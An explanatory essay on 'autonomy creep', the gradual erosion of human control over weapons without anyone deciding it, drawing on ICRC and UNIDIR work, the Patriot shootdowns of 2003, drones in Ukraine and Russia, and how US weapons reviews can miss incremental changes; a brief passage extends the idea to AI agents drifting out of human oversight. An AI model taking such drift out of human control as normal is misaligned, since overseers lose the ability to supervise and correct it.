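# Autonomy creep: how machines gain autonomy without anyone deciding that they should

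## What is autonomy creep, and who has warned of it?

Autonomy creep is the growth of a machine's autonomy through small steps, when no responsible authority has decided on their combined effect on the human role. The concern comes mainly from the debate on autonomous weapon systems, which, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. For example, an early version of a gun that shoots down incoming rockets might show its operator a threat and wait for permission to fire. A later version might fire unless the operator objects, and the one after that might leave too little time to object. Each change has a good reason, but the operator ends up with a much smaller role than any commander or minister chose. People now make similar arguments about AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal by planning and taking actions with software tools.

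A case counts as autonomy creep only if the human role shrinks over several steps and nobody with the authority to approve the total change decided on it. Suppose a defence ministry orders a weapon that fires by itself and fields it in five stages over ten years. The autonomy grows gradually, but this isn't autonomy creep because the ministry chose it, and critics know whose decision to challenge. In autonomy creep, officials may well have approved every upgrade, but nobody considered their combined effect. The two are hard to tell apart in practice because the difference depends on what people inside an institution knew and intended.

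This is a working definition. The phrase "autonomy creep" has no known founding text, and the people who have described the pattern mostly use related terms such as "incrementality" or "creeping autonomy".

### Functions and loops

The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) argued in *Framing Discussions on the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014) that autonomy belongs to a function and is "not an object in itself". It rejected treating a weapon's autonomy as a single number. A vehicle may navigate across country by itself while a person chooses every target, and its crew may be able to switch the autonomy of one function on or off. Autonomy can therefore grow in one function while the others stay the same. UNIDIR added that a change of environment can alter what is acceptable even when the machine stays the same.

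Autonomy matters far more in some functions than in others. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation behind the Geneva Conventions, calls selecting and attacking targets "critical functions". A drone that gains the ability to land itself has become more autonomous, but not in a critical function, and few people in the debate object to that.

Another set of terms describes the human's role. With a human in the loop, a person approves each action. With a human on the loop, the machine acts while a person supervises and can intervene. With the human out of the loop, the person does neither. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI systems that build, defend and test software, treats these as stages in a familiar progression and calls the movement through them "drift". In its account, the human at the last stage only receives a summary afterwards.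 These terms don't indicate how well a person can do the job, since an operator counts as on the loop whether they have two seconds to veto a shot or ten minutes.

### Where the warnings come from

The American law professors Anderson and Waxman (2012) gave an early and clear statement of the idea in *Law and Ethics for Robot Soldiers*. They predicted that lethal autonomous machines would enter the battlefield "incrementally, one small step at a time". Better sensors and computers would make these machines possible, while the faster pace of operations and political pressure to protect soldiers and civilians would create demand for them.

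One of their examples is a small armed robot that protects peacekeepers from snipers. At first it looks for the signatures of enemy weapons and alerts a soldier, who decides whether to shoot. In the next version the robot starts the attack and the soldier can only veto it. Then the army realises that an enemy could jam or hack the radio link, and one remedy is to cut the link and let the robot run on its own programming. *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a fuller essay by Anderson and Waxman a year later, adds a step between the veto and the cutting of the link, at which the robot fires by itself and requests authorisation only when the expected civilian damage is above a set level.

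Anderson and Waxman expected armed forces to phase out real-time human decisions to fix some problem "unrelated to autonomy", such as a slow response. In the robot example, the soldier's role disappears as a by-product of protecting a radio link, though nobody set out to remove it. This comes close to the second condition in the definition. But they also cite a 2009 plan by the US Air Force, whose planners did have the larger change in view and openly expected humans to move from "in" the loop to "on" it.

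The ICRC discussed the theme in March 2016 at a meeting of 20 states and 14 individual experts in Versoix, Switzerland. ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016) gives the starting point as the "incremental increase of autonomy" in the critical functions of weapons. Much of the discussion was about weapons already in service, such as C-RAM, which defends bases against rockets and mortar shells and has some autonomy in detecting, tracking, selecting and attacking them. One speaker stressed that a commander still decides when to activate C-RAM, watches it and can stop it at any time, and that lawyers review it periodically. At least 30 states had similar defences. Although these systems are good evidence that autonomy is growing, they are rather poor evidence of creep, since states bought them for exactly what they do.

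At Versoix, Kerstin Vignard of UNIDIR did raise the possibility of autonomy growing without anyone deciding that it should, and urged states not to cede their responsibilities to a machine, "even unintentionally". But in the same talk, which the ICRC printed with its report, Vignard thought gradual growth under military oversight would be easier to control than the alternative of somebody arming a civilian autonomous machine and taking everyone by surprise.

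In a 2017 article for the World Economic Forum, *The trouble with trying to ban 'killer robots'*, Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, wrote that automation had been "slowly creeping into weapons with each successive generation" for 70 years. First came homing torpedoes and missiles, which nobody can recall after launch, though a human has picked the target. Then came radars that help to classify objects. By 2017 more than 30 countries had defensive weapons that search for targets and fire on them under human supervision. Scharre compared this with cars, where automation has taken over emergency braking, lane keeping and parking one at a time, so the line where autonomy begins looks clear from a distance but is fuzzy up close.

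The comparison illustrates gradual change well, but it is less helpful on the question of who decided, because carmakers choose to add lane keeping and drivers choose to buy it. Scharre's military history also includes many deliberate choices. Countries adopted systems to shoot down anti-tank rockets because no human can react in time, and they knew that this took the human out of the decision to fire. Scharre did not present the trend as plainly bad, and allowed that future machines might choose targets better than people do.

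### Three conclusions from one observation

Anderson and Waxman see gradual change as a reason not to ban autonomous weapons. They say opponents talk as if there were an identifiable point at which a human-controlled weapon becomes a machine-controlled one. If the human role erodes slowly and indistinctly, they argue, there is no such point, and agreement among states on what a treaty prohibits is "unattainable". They want the United States to develop its own standards alongside the technology, apply them from the research stage onwards, explain them in public and persuade its allies to share them. They concede that incremental change does not refute the moral objection to letting machines kill. They also argue that a ban would forfeit weapons that might one day spare civilians, but that argument does not depend on whether the weapons arrive gradually.

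Two years later, Anderson, Reisner and Waxman (2014) observed in *Adapting the Law of Armed Conflict to Autonomous Weapon Systems* that a nearly autonomous weapon with a human override has basically the same architecture as one without. Whoever can build the first can probably reprogram it to run without the override. An outside observer could hardly tell which version was in use, because much depends on how an army crews the weapon, trains the operators and exercises oversight. A ban would therefore be easy to evade and very hard to enforce.

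As a claim about definitions, this is too strong, because weapons law has drawn lines across continuous scales before. The St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, which Anderson and Waxman mention themselves, banned some munitions that weigh less than 400 grams, though nothing about a munition changes sharply at that weight. A line can also depend on something other than the degree of autonomy. The ICRC regards landmines as rudimentary autonomous weapons, because they explode without human intervention. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* recounts that states restricted mines in 1980, tightened the restrictions in 1996, and in 1997 opted by an overwhelming majority to ban those that a person sets off. The ban does not cover anti-vehicle mines, so the line depends on the target.

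Even the core definition has proved easier to agree on than the argument implies. The ICRC and many states now define an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. This is almost word for word the definition in a 2012 US Defense Department directive. Applying the definition is harder, as Anderson and Waxman foresaw, because somebody must still judge whether a given operator has a real enough role. Sauer, in *Stepping back from the brink*, calls multilateral regulation "difficult, yet imperative and feasible", which seems about right as a description of drawing lines.

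The enforcement argument is stronger. An inspector can weigh a shell but cannot see from the outside whether a weapon's software requires a human's consent. This also counts against Anderson and Waxman's own remedy, because if outsiders cannot tell whether a weapon is running autonomously, they cannot easily tell whether a state is keeping to its own standards. Anderson and Waxman accept that the United States could not be very open about its test results and offer openness about its vetting procedures instead, so rivals would have to take a good deal on trust.

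The ICRC instead concluded from this gradual growth that experience with weapons already in use can show where the limits on critical functions should lie. It based its definition on the role of the human, so the definition covers any weapon that selects and attacks targets by itself, whether its makers call it "highly automated" or "fully autonomous", and needs no threshold for how clever the machine must be. Some participants at Versoix found the definition too broad because it includes existing weapons that states regard as lawful. The ICRC answered that it was not using the definition to establish a prohibition, and one participant defended the breadth because it let people study what keeps existing weapons within the law.

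One speaker at the meeting also pointed out that the human role in the rest of the targeting process matters, and that the danger lies in handing over too many tasks overall. A limit on critical functions applies when a machine takes over selecting and attacking targets. It does little about the earlier steps, when software finds and recommends targets and a person still approves each one. The ICRC's main legal paper on autonomous weapons does not cover such decision-support tools. *Artificial Intelligence, Weapons Systems and Human Control*, published by E-International Relations, warns that interaction between people and machines is increasingly compromising human control, even when the machines are far from deciding on their own. That concern falls largely outside both the limit on critical functions and the ICRC paper.

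Scharre concluded that rules should be written about people. Rules that describe what machines can or cannot do go out of date, he argued, but "humans stay the same", so a principle about the human part in the use of force could last for years. States were already trying out versions of such a principle. Some spoke of "meaningful human control", a proposed standard that humans keep real, informed control and not just a nominal role, and others of "appropriate human judgment". Amoroso and Tamburrini support this approach in *Toward a normative model of meaningful human control over weapons systems*. They find it "more tractable" to ask what control humans ought to exert than to ask where automation ends and autonomy begins.

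Scharre's approach is probably more tractable, and it addresses human control, which creep erodes. But people can agree on a phrase and disagree about what it means. The ICRC noted in 2016 that government experts broadly agreed on the need for human control but were much less clear about its type and degree. Humans may also not stay the same in the way the approach requires. UNIDIR expected people's trust in machine decisions to change as autonomous machines became part of daily life. Anderson and Waxman likewise expected basic notions about human and machine decisions to evolve with driverless cars and robot surgery. If so, as human control shrinks, people may accept less of it as meaningful, and a rule requiring meaningful control would weaken without anyone amending it. The approach needs some fixed requirements, such as how much an operator must know and how long the operator must have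 to act.

### The Red Cross's position in 2026

The ICRC's tone at Versoix was exploratory, but since 2021 it has called for new binding law. In its fullest statement, from October 2025 and updated that December, it proposes prohibiting autonomous weapons that target people directly and those whose effects their users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. For all other autonomous weapons, it wants limits on the types of target and on the duration, area and scale of use, and it wants armed forces to use them only where no civilians are present. A human would also have to be able to supervise the weapon and switch it off in time or, where that is not feasible, the weapon would have to destroy or neutralise itself.

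The organisation pressed this case throughout 2026. In June, ICRC's *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* (2026) urged states to launch negotiations on a new protocol at a November review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. In August the ICRC (2026) published a working paper on what a binding instrument should contain. A statement of 18 November, ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026), warned that states must act now to preserve meaningful human control. Six days later the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, took the same message to the UN Security Council (*ICRC president*, 2026).

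The limits on use are the most directly relevant to creep. According to the ICRC, armed forces typically use autonomous weapons against objects such as missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians, and almost always with a human supervisor who can intervene. It warns that constraints on where these weapons may operate, and against what, have recently tended to loosen, and fears that the resulting patterns may become hard to reverse. These constraints can loosen without any change to a weapon's design. Some of the loosening is clearly deliberate, since the trends the ICRC lists include investment in "offensive" weapons such as loitering munitions, which wait over an area for a target. The ICRC does not try to establish whether any government has decided on the change as a whole.

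## How can a weapon gain autonomy without anyone deciding that it should?

A weapon can gain autonomy in at least four ways without anyone approving the overall result. Engineers may add a function in an upgrade, or commanders may send an unchanged weapon into more cluttered surroundings. Crews may come to rely daily on an automatic mode designed for emergencies. Operators may keep the approval button but stop checking what they approve. The American Patriot air defence system went through something like all four.

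### Four routes

Upgrades are easy to miss because armed forces built their procedures around hardware. In Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), Gerald Mako of the Cambridge Central Asia Forum points out that they write rules for a piece of equipment, buy it and maintain it. Those steps don't account for a software update that arrives a week later and greatly expands what the equipment can do. An upgrade can also change an operator's job without anyone examining the change. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of military accidents, quotes a US Navy review of a 2017 collision that killed ten sailors on the USS John McCain. The review found a "tendency of designers to add automation" without considering its effect on operators who had trained on older equipment. The McCain's problem was in its navigation software, but weapon designers can make the same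 omission.

A change of surroundings is even harder to notice, because the machine stays the same. In 2014, UNIDIR reported a concern that autonomous weapons would start out in uncluttered places and "steadily migrate into more complex ones", perhaps without a new legal or policy review. Suppose a ship's gun fires at anything small and fast that heads towards it. On the open sea, almost nothing except a missile fits that description, so the officer who switches the gun on has in effect decided what it will hit. Near a coastal airfield, light aircraft may fit it too. The officer flips the same switch, but the software now does sorting that was unnecessary on the open sea.

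A weapon's emergency mode can become its normal mode. Designers include an automatic mode for mass attacks that would overwhelm a human crew. The mode works, the crew gets used to it, and switching it off starts to seem riskier than leaving it on.

The remaining route is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, observed that it develops when a long run without failures makes operators complacent, so they skip checks they would otherwise make. Staying alert for hours while nothing happens is hard mental work, and people do it badly. They also lose skills they no longer practise, so they are slower to step in when something goes wrong. The campaign group Article 36, which UNIDIR cites, described the extreme case as a person who presses a "fire button"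 whenever a light comes on and knows nothing else. Every shot needs that person's approval, so they are in the loop, but they contribute nothing to the decision.

Andrew Hoskins, a professor at the University of Edinburgh who studies AI and war, goes further in UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* He calls the human-in-the-loop framework "a nonsensical argument" because operators are almost always under pressure to defer to the machine's speed and authority. This is too sweeping as a claim about all weapons, because an operator with ten minutes and a separate view of the target can disagree with the software and be right. But Hawley comes close to the same conclusion about fast air defence, and thinks it unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably.

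Three pressures push weapons along these routes. Speed matters most in missile defence, where a crew may have too little time to take part in each step. Jamming matters most for drones, because a pilot who loses the radio link can no longer steer. Staffing matters everywhere, because one operator overseeing several machines costs less than several operators. UNIDIR doubted that autonomy saves money once an army has to compete with private firms for software developers, and it wanted much closer scrutiny of the claim that future wars will require superhuman reaction times. It also noted that giving machines decisions about attacks runs against a trend in many armed forces, which have centralised those decisions because modern communications allow it and a mistake can be politically damaging.

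### An invented example

In this hypothetical example, an army buys a small attack drone that a pilot flies by video. Over three years, the manufacturer sends out four software updates. Each of the drone's functions resembles something real drones already do.

| Update | What it adds | What the pilot still decides |
|---|---|---|
| None (as bought) | Nothing | Where to fly, what to look for, what to attack, how to steer the dive, and whether to break off before impact |
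| Navigation | The drone flies to a chosen area without satellite signals | Everything except the route |
| Tracking | The camera stays on an object that the pilot has marked | What to mark, whether to attack, how to steer the dive, and whether to break off |
| Terminal guidance | The drone flies the last stretch by itself, even if jamming cuts the link | What to mark and whether to attack; the pilot can break off only while the link holds |
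| Target suggestion | Software searches the video and highlights likely vehicles | Whether to accept a suggestion, and whether to break off while the link holds |

Each of the four updates solves a real problem. Navigation helps when an enemy jams satellite signals, tracking spares the pilot a tiring task, terminal guidance keeps drones from crashing when the link drops, and target suggestions help pilots find camouflaged trucks. After all four, a person still approves each target, so the drone does not meet the usual definition of an autonomous weapon system. An official who checked each update against that definition would pass every one.

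The pilot's role can shrink further without any new software. Suppose the army is short of pilots and gives each of them six drones. If every drone makes a suggestion twice a minute, the pilot has five seconds to consider each one. The staff officer who drew up the rota may never have thought of it as a decision about targeting. This is autonomy creep if nobody more senior considered the combined effect either.

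### The Patriot

The US Army fielded the Patriot in January 1984. In semi-automatic mode, the system does not fire until an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley, who worked with Patriot for more than 35 years, learned from one of the contractor's engineers that the logic of the automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American anti-missile system of the 1970s. Safeguard was designed to counter a nuclear attack at the edge of space, where letting a computer fight the battle was reasonable. From the start, the Patriot has operated lower down, in crowded air, where it is much more likely to mistake one object for another.

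The Army knew at first that this was a problem. Early studies, in which Hawley took part, suggested that the automatic mode was unsuitable against ordinary aircraft, and the guidance at fielding was not to use it. From 1988, upgrades gave the Patriot a limited ability to hit short-range ballistic missiles. These arrive too fast for a human to take part in each step, so crews switched to automatic to engage Iraqi Scuds in the 1991 Gulf War. There were stories of near misses on friendly aircraft, but the Patriot shot none down. After the war, the Army was proud of the system and kept relying on the automatic mode. It also used less experienced crews and cut their training. Hawley wrote a paper in 1992 warning of trouble, but he could not persuade the people who developed the system and its training.

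In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18. Both men in the Tornado and the pilot of the F-18 died. By Hawley's count, these were two of the system's 11 engagements in that war.

The system had classified the Tornado as a radar-homing missile, and the rules allowed the crew to fire in self-defence. Afterwards commanders wanted an extra human check before any launch. They left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that it could not fire until someone made a launcher ready. Then radar interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The director wanted only to prepare, and either did not know or did not remember that the batteries were in automatic mode, which made this an order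 to fire in effect. The first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for a ballistic missile that did not exist, and its seeker found the F-18.

An Army board recommended a reprimand for the director. Hawley thought this was unfair because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. Hawley argues that the Army trusted the system naively, did not prepare its crews to supervise it, and did not accept that supervising a machine is a different job from operating one. In Hawley's view, an inadequately trained crew leaves the Army with "a de facto fully automated system", whatever the official mode.

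*Machine Failing* also uses the shootdowns as one of its cases, but stresses flaws in how armed forces buy systems and develop software. The two explanations fit together fairly well. Hawley also complains that the Pentagon locks in requirements early and does most of its testing too late to make changes, and that the automatic mode gave operators few chances to influence an engagement. If so, the system's design had already removed part of the human role, and better training could have restored only some of it.

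The Patriot clearly meets the first condition of autonomy creep, since the human role shrank over several steps in about two decades. It is less clear whether it meets the second, that no responsible authority decided on the combined effect. Hawley writes that the Army had "chosen" the automatic mode after 1991, which sounds like a decision. But the choice of mode and the cuts in training were separate, and their combination left crews unable to supervise the system. Nobody in Hawley's account decided on that result, and official policy required "positive human control" throughout. The Patriot is therefore a good example of autonomy creep in how crews supervised the system, but a doubtful one in the choice of mode. Much of the evidence comes from Hawley, who had predicted the trouble and had an interest in being right, although a warrant officer on the Army's investigation told him that the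 1992 paper had predicted everything that happened.

### Drones in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine has the pressures that the theory describes, above all jamming. Mako notes that drones there now fairly commonly fly without a constant live link to a human. A pilot can still choose the target, such as a truck, and let the drone finish the attack. In March 2026, soldiers of Ukraine's Khartiia brigade described a system that goes further, the Bumblebee drones made by Eric Schmidt's company Swift Beat. LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* (2026) reports that AI helps these drones pick out a particular target, lock on and complete the attack, and that they can work with or without a pilot, including under jamming.

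The best-known case became public on 10 June 2026. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, told *New Scientist* that ten quadcopters had attacked Russian positions near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar about two years earlier in what the press calls "Terminator mode". The drones had no link to an operator, sent back no video, and searched an area and struck whatever they recognised as a target. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) repeats his account that piloted drones afterwards found "a couple of soldiers, one truck". Kyiv has not confirmed the attack, and UNITED24 Media wrote in August that his statements were still the only evidence for it.

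If the account is right, the test was not autonomy creep, because somebody removed the human role deliberately and in a single step. They programmed the drones, switched on the mode and launched them to see what would happen. The test also does not appear to have led directly to routine use. The reports describe it as a one-off, and one academic consulted by *New Scientist* inferred that it must have shown the military value of keeping humans involved.

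Ukraine's everyday practice is a more plausible place to look for autonomy creep. The defence ministry's current rules forbid fully autonomous operation and require a human to verify targets in the final stage. But according to UNITED24 Media, the country has no official policy on deploying AI-driven autonomous weapons, and officials at the event where Kokhanovskyy spoke indicated that the government was discussing looser rules with defence companies. Front-line units might start flying without a pilot whenever jamming is bad, and the ministry might later rewrite its rules to match. Mako fears something similar in the US armed forces, where commanders might treat removing the human as a practical necessity before their superiors have approved it. Establishing whether this has happened in Ukraine would require knowing how often crews attack without a pilot's approval and who allowed it, but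 armies at war rarely publish that information.

Russia's use of autonomy looks more deliberate. On 3 July 2026, *AI-Controlled Russian Drones Spotted in Mass Use in Zaporizhzhia* (Zakharchenko, 2026) reported on new AI-enabled versions of the Molniya attack drone. Three days later, a Molniya struck a petrol station in the city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) reports that its operators had programmed it to destroy propane tanks, and that forensic analysis found it was flying with no link to a human. It failed to clear a building and exploded near people sheltering there. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) cites experts who believe these were the first deaths Russia had caused without a human in the loop.

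Castellanos-Jankiewicz uses the strike to argue that international law needs new rules, because the operators selected "a target category, not a victim". This is a serious problem for assigning blame, but it should not count as evidence of autonomy creep, because somebody intended the drone to fly and attack without a link, even if nobody intended those three deaths. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, reports that Russia has been developing such guidance since 2023 and used drones equipped with it against Kyiv on 2 December 2026. Some of its designs can now find, select and strike targets without an operator.

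### Control returned, and autonomy on order

Some weapons have moved the other way, towards more human control. Israel's Harpy, which loiters over an area and dives on enemy radars, needs no human after launch. The same manufacturer's later Harop has a camera and a data link that let an operator choose the target and call off the attack. UNIDIR noted that the Royal Air Force described its Brimstone missile in 2003 as "fully autonomous". The original version used radar to search for armoured vehicles. For use in Afghanistan, the RAF later bought a version with an added laser seeker, which lets a person mark the exact vehicle to hit. UNIDIR feared that weapons would be moved to more cluttered surroundings without review, but in this case the move led the RAF to ask for more human control.

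The Patriot also lost some of its autonomy. After the F-18 shootdown, the US Air Force, which had operational control of the batteries, forbade them to fire without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley reported in 2017 that similar restrictions were still in force, although a crew that must ask permission may be too late to stop a ballistic missile. The Army added checks before firing and began to teach crews to question the system's identifications. All these changes came only after three deaths, and in tests of later software upgrades Hawley still saw incidents like those of 2003.

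Even jamming, which led to autonomy in the case of Anderson and Waxman's armed robot, can be countered without it. Many Ukrainian units now control drones through a trailing fibre-optic cable instead of a radio link, so the enemy has no signal to jam and a pilot can keep flying the drone all the way to the target. *20% to 70%: Ukraine's National Guard rewired its drone war around cables* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that such drones now make up 70% of those the National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. These cases show that autonomy does not always grow, though it may still grow unnoticed where nobody is looking for a reason to stop it.

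Other growth in autonomy is openly ordered from the top. On 30 September 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) says it is to "fuse and enhance military drone ops". A memo of 30 November aims for the command to begin operating by 1 October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Creating the command requires legislation, so Congress will have a chance to debate it, but according to the memo the defence secretary can delegate existing powers if no law passes in time.

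The Pentagon's decision to have many more autonomous machines is an announced policy with a named official behind it, so the decision itself is not autonomy creep. But it does not settle how much the machines' operators will do. The memo, as Vincent reports it, covers the speed and cost of building and buying unmanned systems, career fields for robotics, and the choice of a commander. It does not set out what part humans will play in choosing targets. If operators end up with a much smaller role because each has too many drones to watch, the order to create the command will not be evidence that anyone chose that result.

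## Can weapons reviews and human-control rules catch gradual change?

A review can stop autonomy creep by having someone with the power to reject the weapon examine the whole of it as it now works. Even a bad approval means that someone has decided to allow the weapon's autonomy, so it is no longer creep. But something has to trigger the review. A new weapon comes with a contract and a budget, so it is obvious when to review it. It is less obvious when a software update or a new staff rota should trigger one, so the rules need to specify how much change requires a review.

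### Article 36 reviews

The main international rule on weapons reviews is Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. It requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Each state runs its own reviews and need not publish them. The United States has not joined the protocol, but the Pentagon requires its own legal reviews, including for modified weapons.

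The treaty does not define "new", so each state decides when a modified weapon counts as new and must be reviewed. Reviewers also ask only whether the weapon is lawful. In the invented example of the attack drone, four software updates left the pilot doing little more than accepting or rejecting suggestions. Because a person approves every target, lawyers could probably find the drone lawful after each update, and they would have no reason to mention how much the pilot's job had shrunk.

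### The American senior review

US policy adds a senior review that goes beyond lawfulness to examine the human role. Under the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version, three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it again before fielding, together with the under secretary for acquisition. They must verify that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and that someone will monitor changes in the weapon's surroundings, data and use that could make it fail.

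Many weapons never reach senior review because the directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected. Their software may find possible targets, point them out, time the shot and guide the weapon to impact, as long as the operator still selects the target. All four updates to the invented drone fit that description, so the drone would not need a senior review.

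Supervised weapons that defend bases, ships and crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks are also exempt if they target objects and not people. Breaking Defense's *DoD's clarified AI policy flashes 'green light' for robotic weapons* gives the Patriot's automatic mode as an example, so the exemption covers the system with the best-documented history of creep. In 2023 the Pentagon added an exemption for supervised weapons that defend unmanned vehicles. Zachary Kallenborn of George Mason University told Breaking Defense that the word "defending" was "doing a ton of work". He imagined a supply-carrying robot dog, armed with a cannon for self-defence, that could wander near enemy tanks and fight them without any senior official having approved the weapon.

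### Which version is the baseline?

The directive also has a clause on modified versions of autonomous weapons that have already passed a senior review. Suppose a fifth update lets the invented drone choose and attack a target by itself once jamming cuts the link. It is now an autonomous weapon, so it needs a senior review. The officials approve it to search two square kilometres of open farmland for tanks, and four more updates follow.

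| Later update | Compared with the version before | Compared with the approved version |
|---|---|---|
| Adds armoured personnel carriers | One more kind of armoured vehicle | One more kind of armoured vehicle |
| Enlarges the search area to three square kilometres | A somewhat larger area | More kinds of target in a larger area |
| Adds military lorries | One more kind of military vehicle | Targets that civilians' vehicles may resemble |
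| Allows searches at the edges of villages | Slightly different terrain | A search for lorries near homes, instead of for tanks in fields |

An official who compares each update with the version before could reasonably pass all four. Likewise, reviewers who treat any increase below 25 per cent as minor will pass four successive increases of 20 per cent, although the total has more than doubled. Because the baseline moves with every update, reviewers never assess the accumulated change. If the baseline is the version that senior officials last approved, it does not change until they review the whole weapon again.

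The directive compares a modified weapon with the approved version. The weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from that version's, so that it falls outside what the officials approved. This rule is well drafted, and under it the drone would need a new review by the fourth update at the latest.

But none of the five items on that list concerns the operator, so an army could give each pilot six drones, or halve the pilots' training, without changing any of them. The armed services must periodically review training and doctrine, but a change in either does not require the senior officials to review the weapon again. The wording also leaves room for an official to judge each item separately and decide that a few more targets, slightly different terrain and a modest software change are each too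 small to count as substantial.

### Who decides what is substantial?

The directive does not define "substantially". The military services, which usually want the weapon, are responsible for submitting it for senior review. A working group of officials from across the Pentagon can advise on whether a weapon needs one, but only when a service asks. Without approval, commanders in the field must not use or modify an exempt weapon in a way that takes it outside the exemption.

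Officials should document why a weapon is exempt, once before development and once before fielding, and that record could later serve as a baseline. The services must also test changes made to a weapon after its first operational tests. But these tests check for lost safety features and unintended attacks, and a drone can pass them while its pilot does less and less.

Outsiders cannot tell how well the Pentagon's review process works. In March 2019, more than six years after the first directive, a Pentagon spokesperson said that "no weapon has been required to undergo the Senior Review". The Pentagon may have developed nothing autonomous enough to require one, or exemptions or waivers may have covered what it had developed. By 2023 it would not comment on particular weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews*. That August,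 a senior official told DefenseScoop that the revised process had begun, but could not say more because the details were classified.

The deputy defence secretary can waive the senior review "in cases of urgent military need". The U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* now requires the Pentagon to tell the congressional defence committees about any waiver within 30 days, with the reason, a description of the weapon and the expected duration. This helps with deliberate exceptions. But creep is more likely when a service decides that a weapon is exempt or that a change is too small to count, and in those cases there is no waiver to report.

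The 2023 directive was probably still in force in late 2026. In July, *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) still argued for updating the directive's definitions, and there has been no clear public sign of a replacement since.

### Meaningful human control

An inspector can apply a human-control rule on any day by asking whether the operator has real control, given the current screen and workload. The inspector does not need to know what the weapon was like a year ago. Such a rule could catch a rota that gives each pilot six drones.

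The campaign group Article 36, which shares its name with the treaty article, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013. Heather Roff and Richard Moyes later suggested that such control requires predictable, reliable and transparent technology, and accurate information for its users. They also suggested that people should be able to act and intervene in time, and that somebody should be accountable.

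Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, distinguish control through the technology, through the conditions of use, and through the interaction between operator and machine. They think the interaction is decisive because it happens when someone uses the weapon. The operator must understand how the system picks targets and where it tends to go wrong, know enough about the situation, and be able to question the machine's conclusion. The operator should also be able to call off the attack.

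This is much more exact than "appropriate" judgement, but it contains no quantities. Bode and Huelss point out in E-International Relations that nobody has settled how predictable or reliable a weapon must be for control to count as meaningful. Some governments reject the idea of meaningful control. Russia objected in 2024 that the concept had no general relation to law and only politicised the talks.

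### Can everyday practice lower the standard?

Bode and Huelss (2022) worry that armed forces will settle what human control means by what they do. Their *Autonomous Weapons Systems and International Norms* defines norms as standards of appropriateness, and argues that these grow out of practice as well as treaties. While diplomats discuss what control ought to mean, engineers and crews gradually establish what seems normal by designing, testing and using weapons, without putting it into words. Autonomy creep could then lower the standard of human control itself. Anderson and Waxman also expected attitudes to shift, as did UNIDIR, but because of driverless cars and other machines in daily life.

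They give the Patriot as an example, saying its fatal errors in 2003 led no one to question its use. That is too strong, because Hawley did question how the Army used it and commanders restricted when crews could fire, though the Army kept the system. Their other example is the Russian S-400, which can reportedly track more than 300 targets and engage more than 36 at once. They doubt that anyone can meaningfully supervise this, yet they find no sign that states consider it unacceptable.

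Bode and Watts looked for the pattern across air defence. They catalogued 28 systems, which at least 60 states have operated, and traced how upgrades changed each one. They recorded how fast each system responds and how many targets it can track or engage at once, as rough indicators of human control. They then examined five shootdowns in detail. Three were of airliners: Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 in 2014 and Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 in 2020. The others were the two Patriot shootdowns of 2003.

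Bode and Watts found that operators had moved from active control to passive supervision as machines took over more tasks. They call the remaining job "minimal but impossibly complex", which matches Hawley's view of supervising the Patriot. The failures led to some changes in how crews worked, but did not lead to wider reconsideration of whether to keep adding automation. Bode and Watts conclude that decades of use have created an unspoken norm that a reduced human role is acceptable.

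The study supports part of this conclusion well, because its catalogue covers enough systems to show that the shift is not limited to the Patriot. The five shootdowns are weaker evidence, because they cannot show how often supervision fails without causing an accident. Response times and target counts measure what a machine can do, but its crew may use much less than its full capability.

Even the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which wants a treaty against autonomous weapons, has given the claim about norms some support. In 2020 it wrote that defences such as Iron Dome and Phalanx seemed to fall within meaningful human control because they work within tight limits, fire at munitions and let a human override them. Those reasons are sensible, though Bode and Watts would reply that an override is of little use if the operator cannot judge when to use it.

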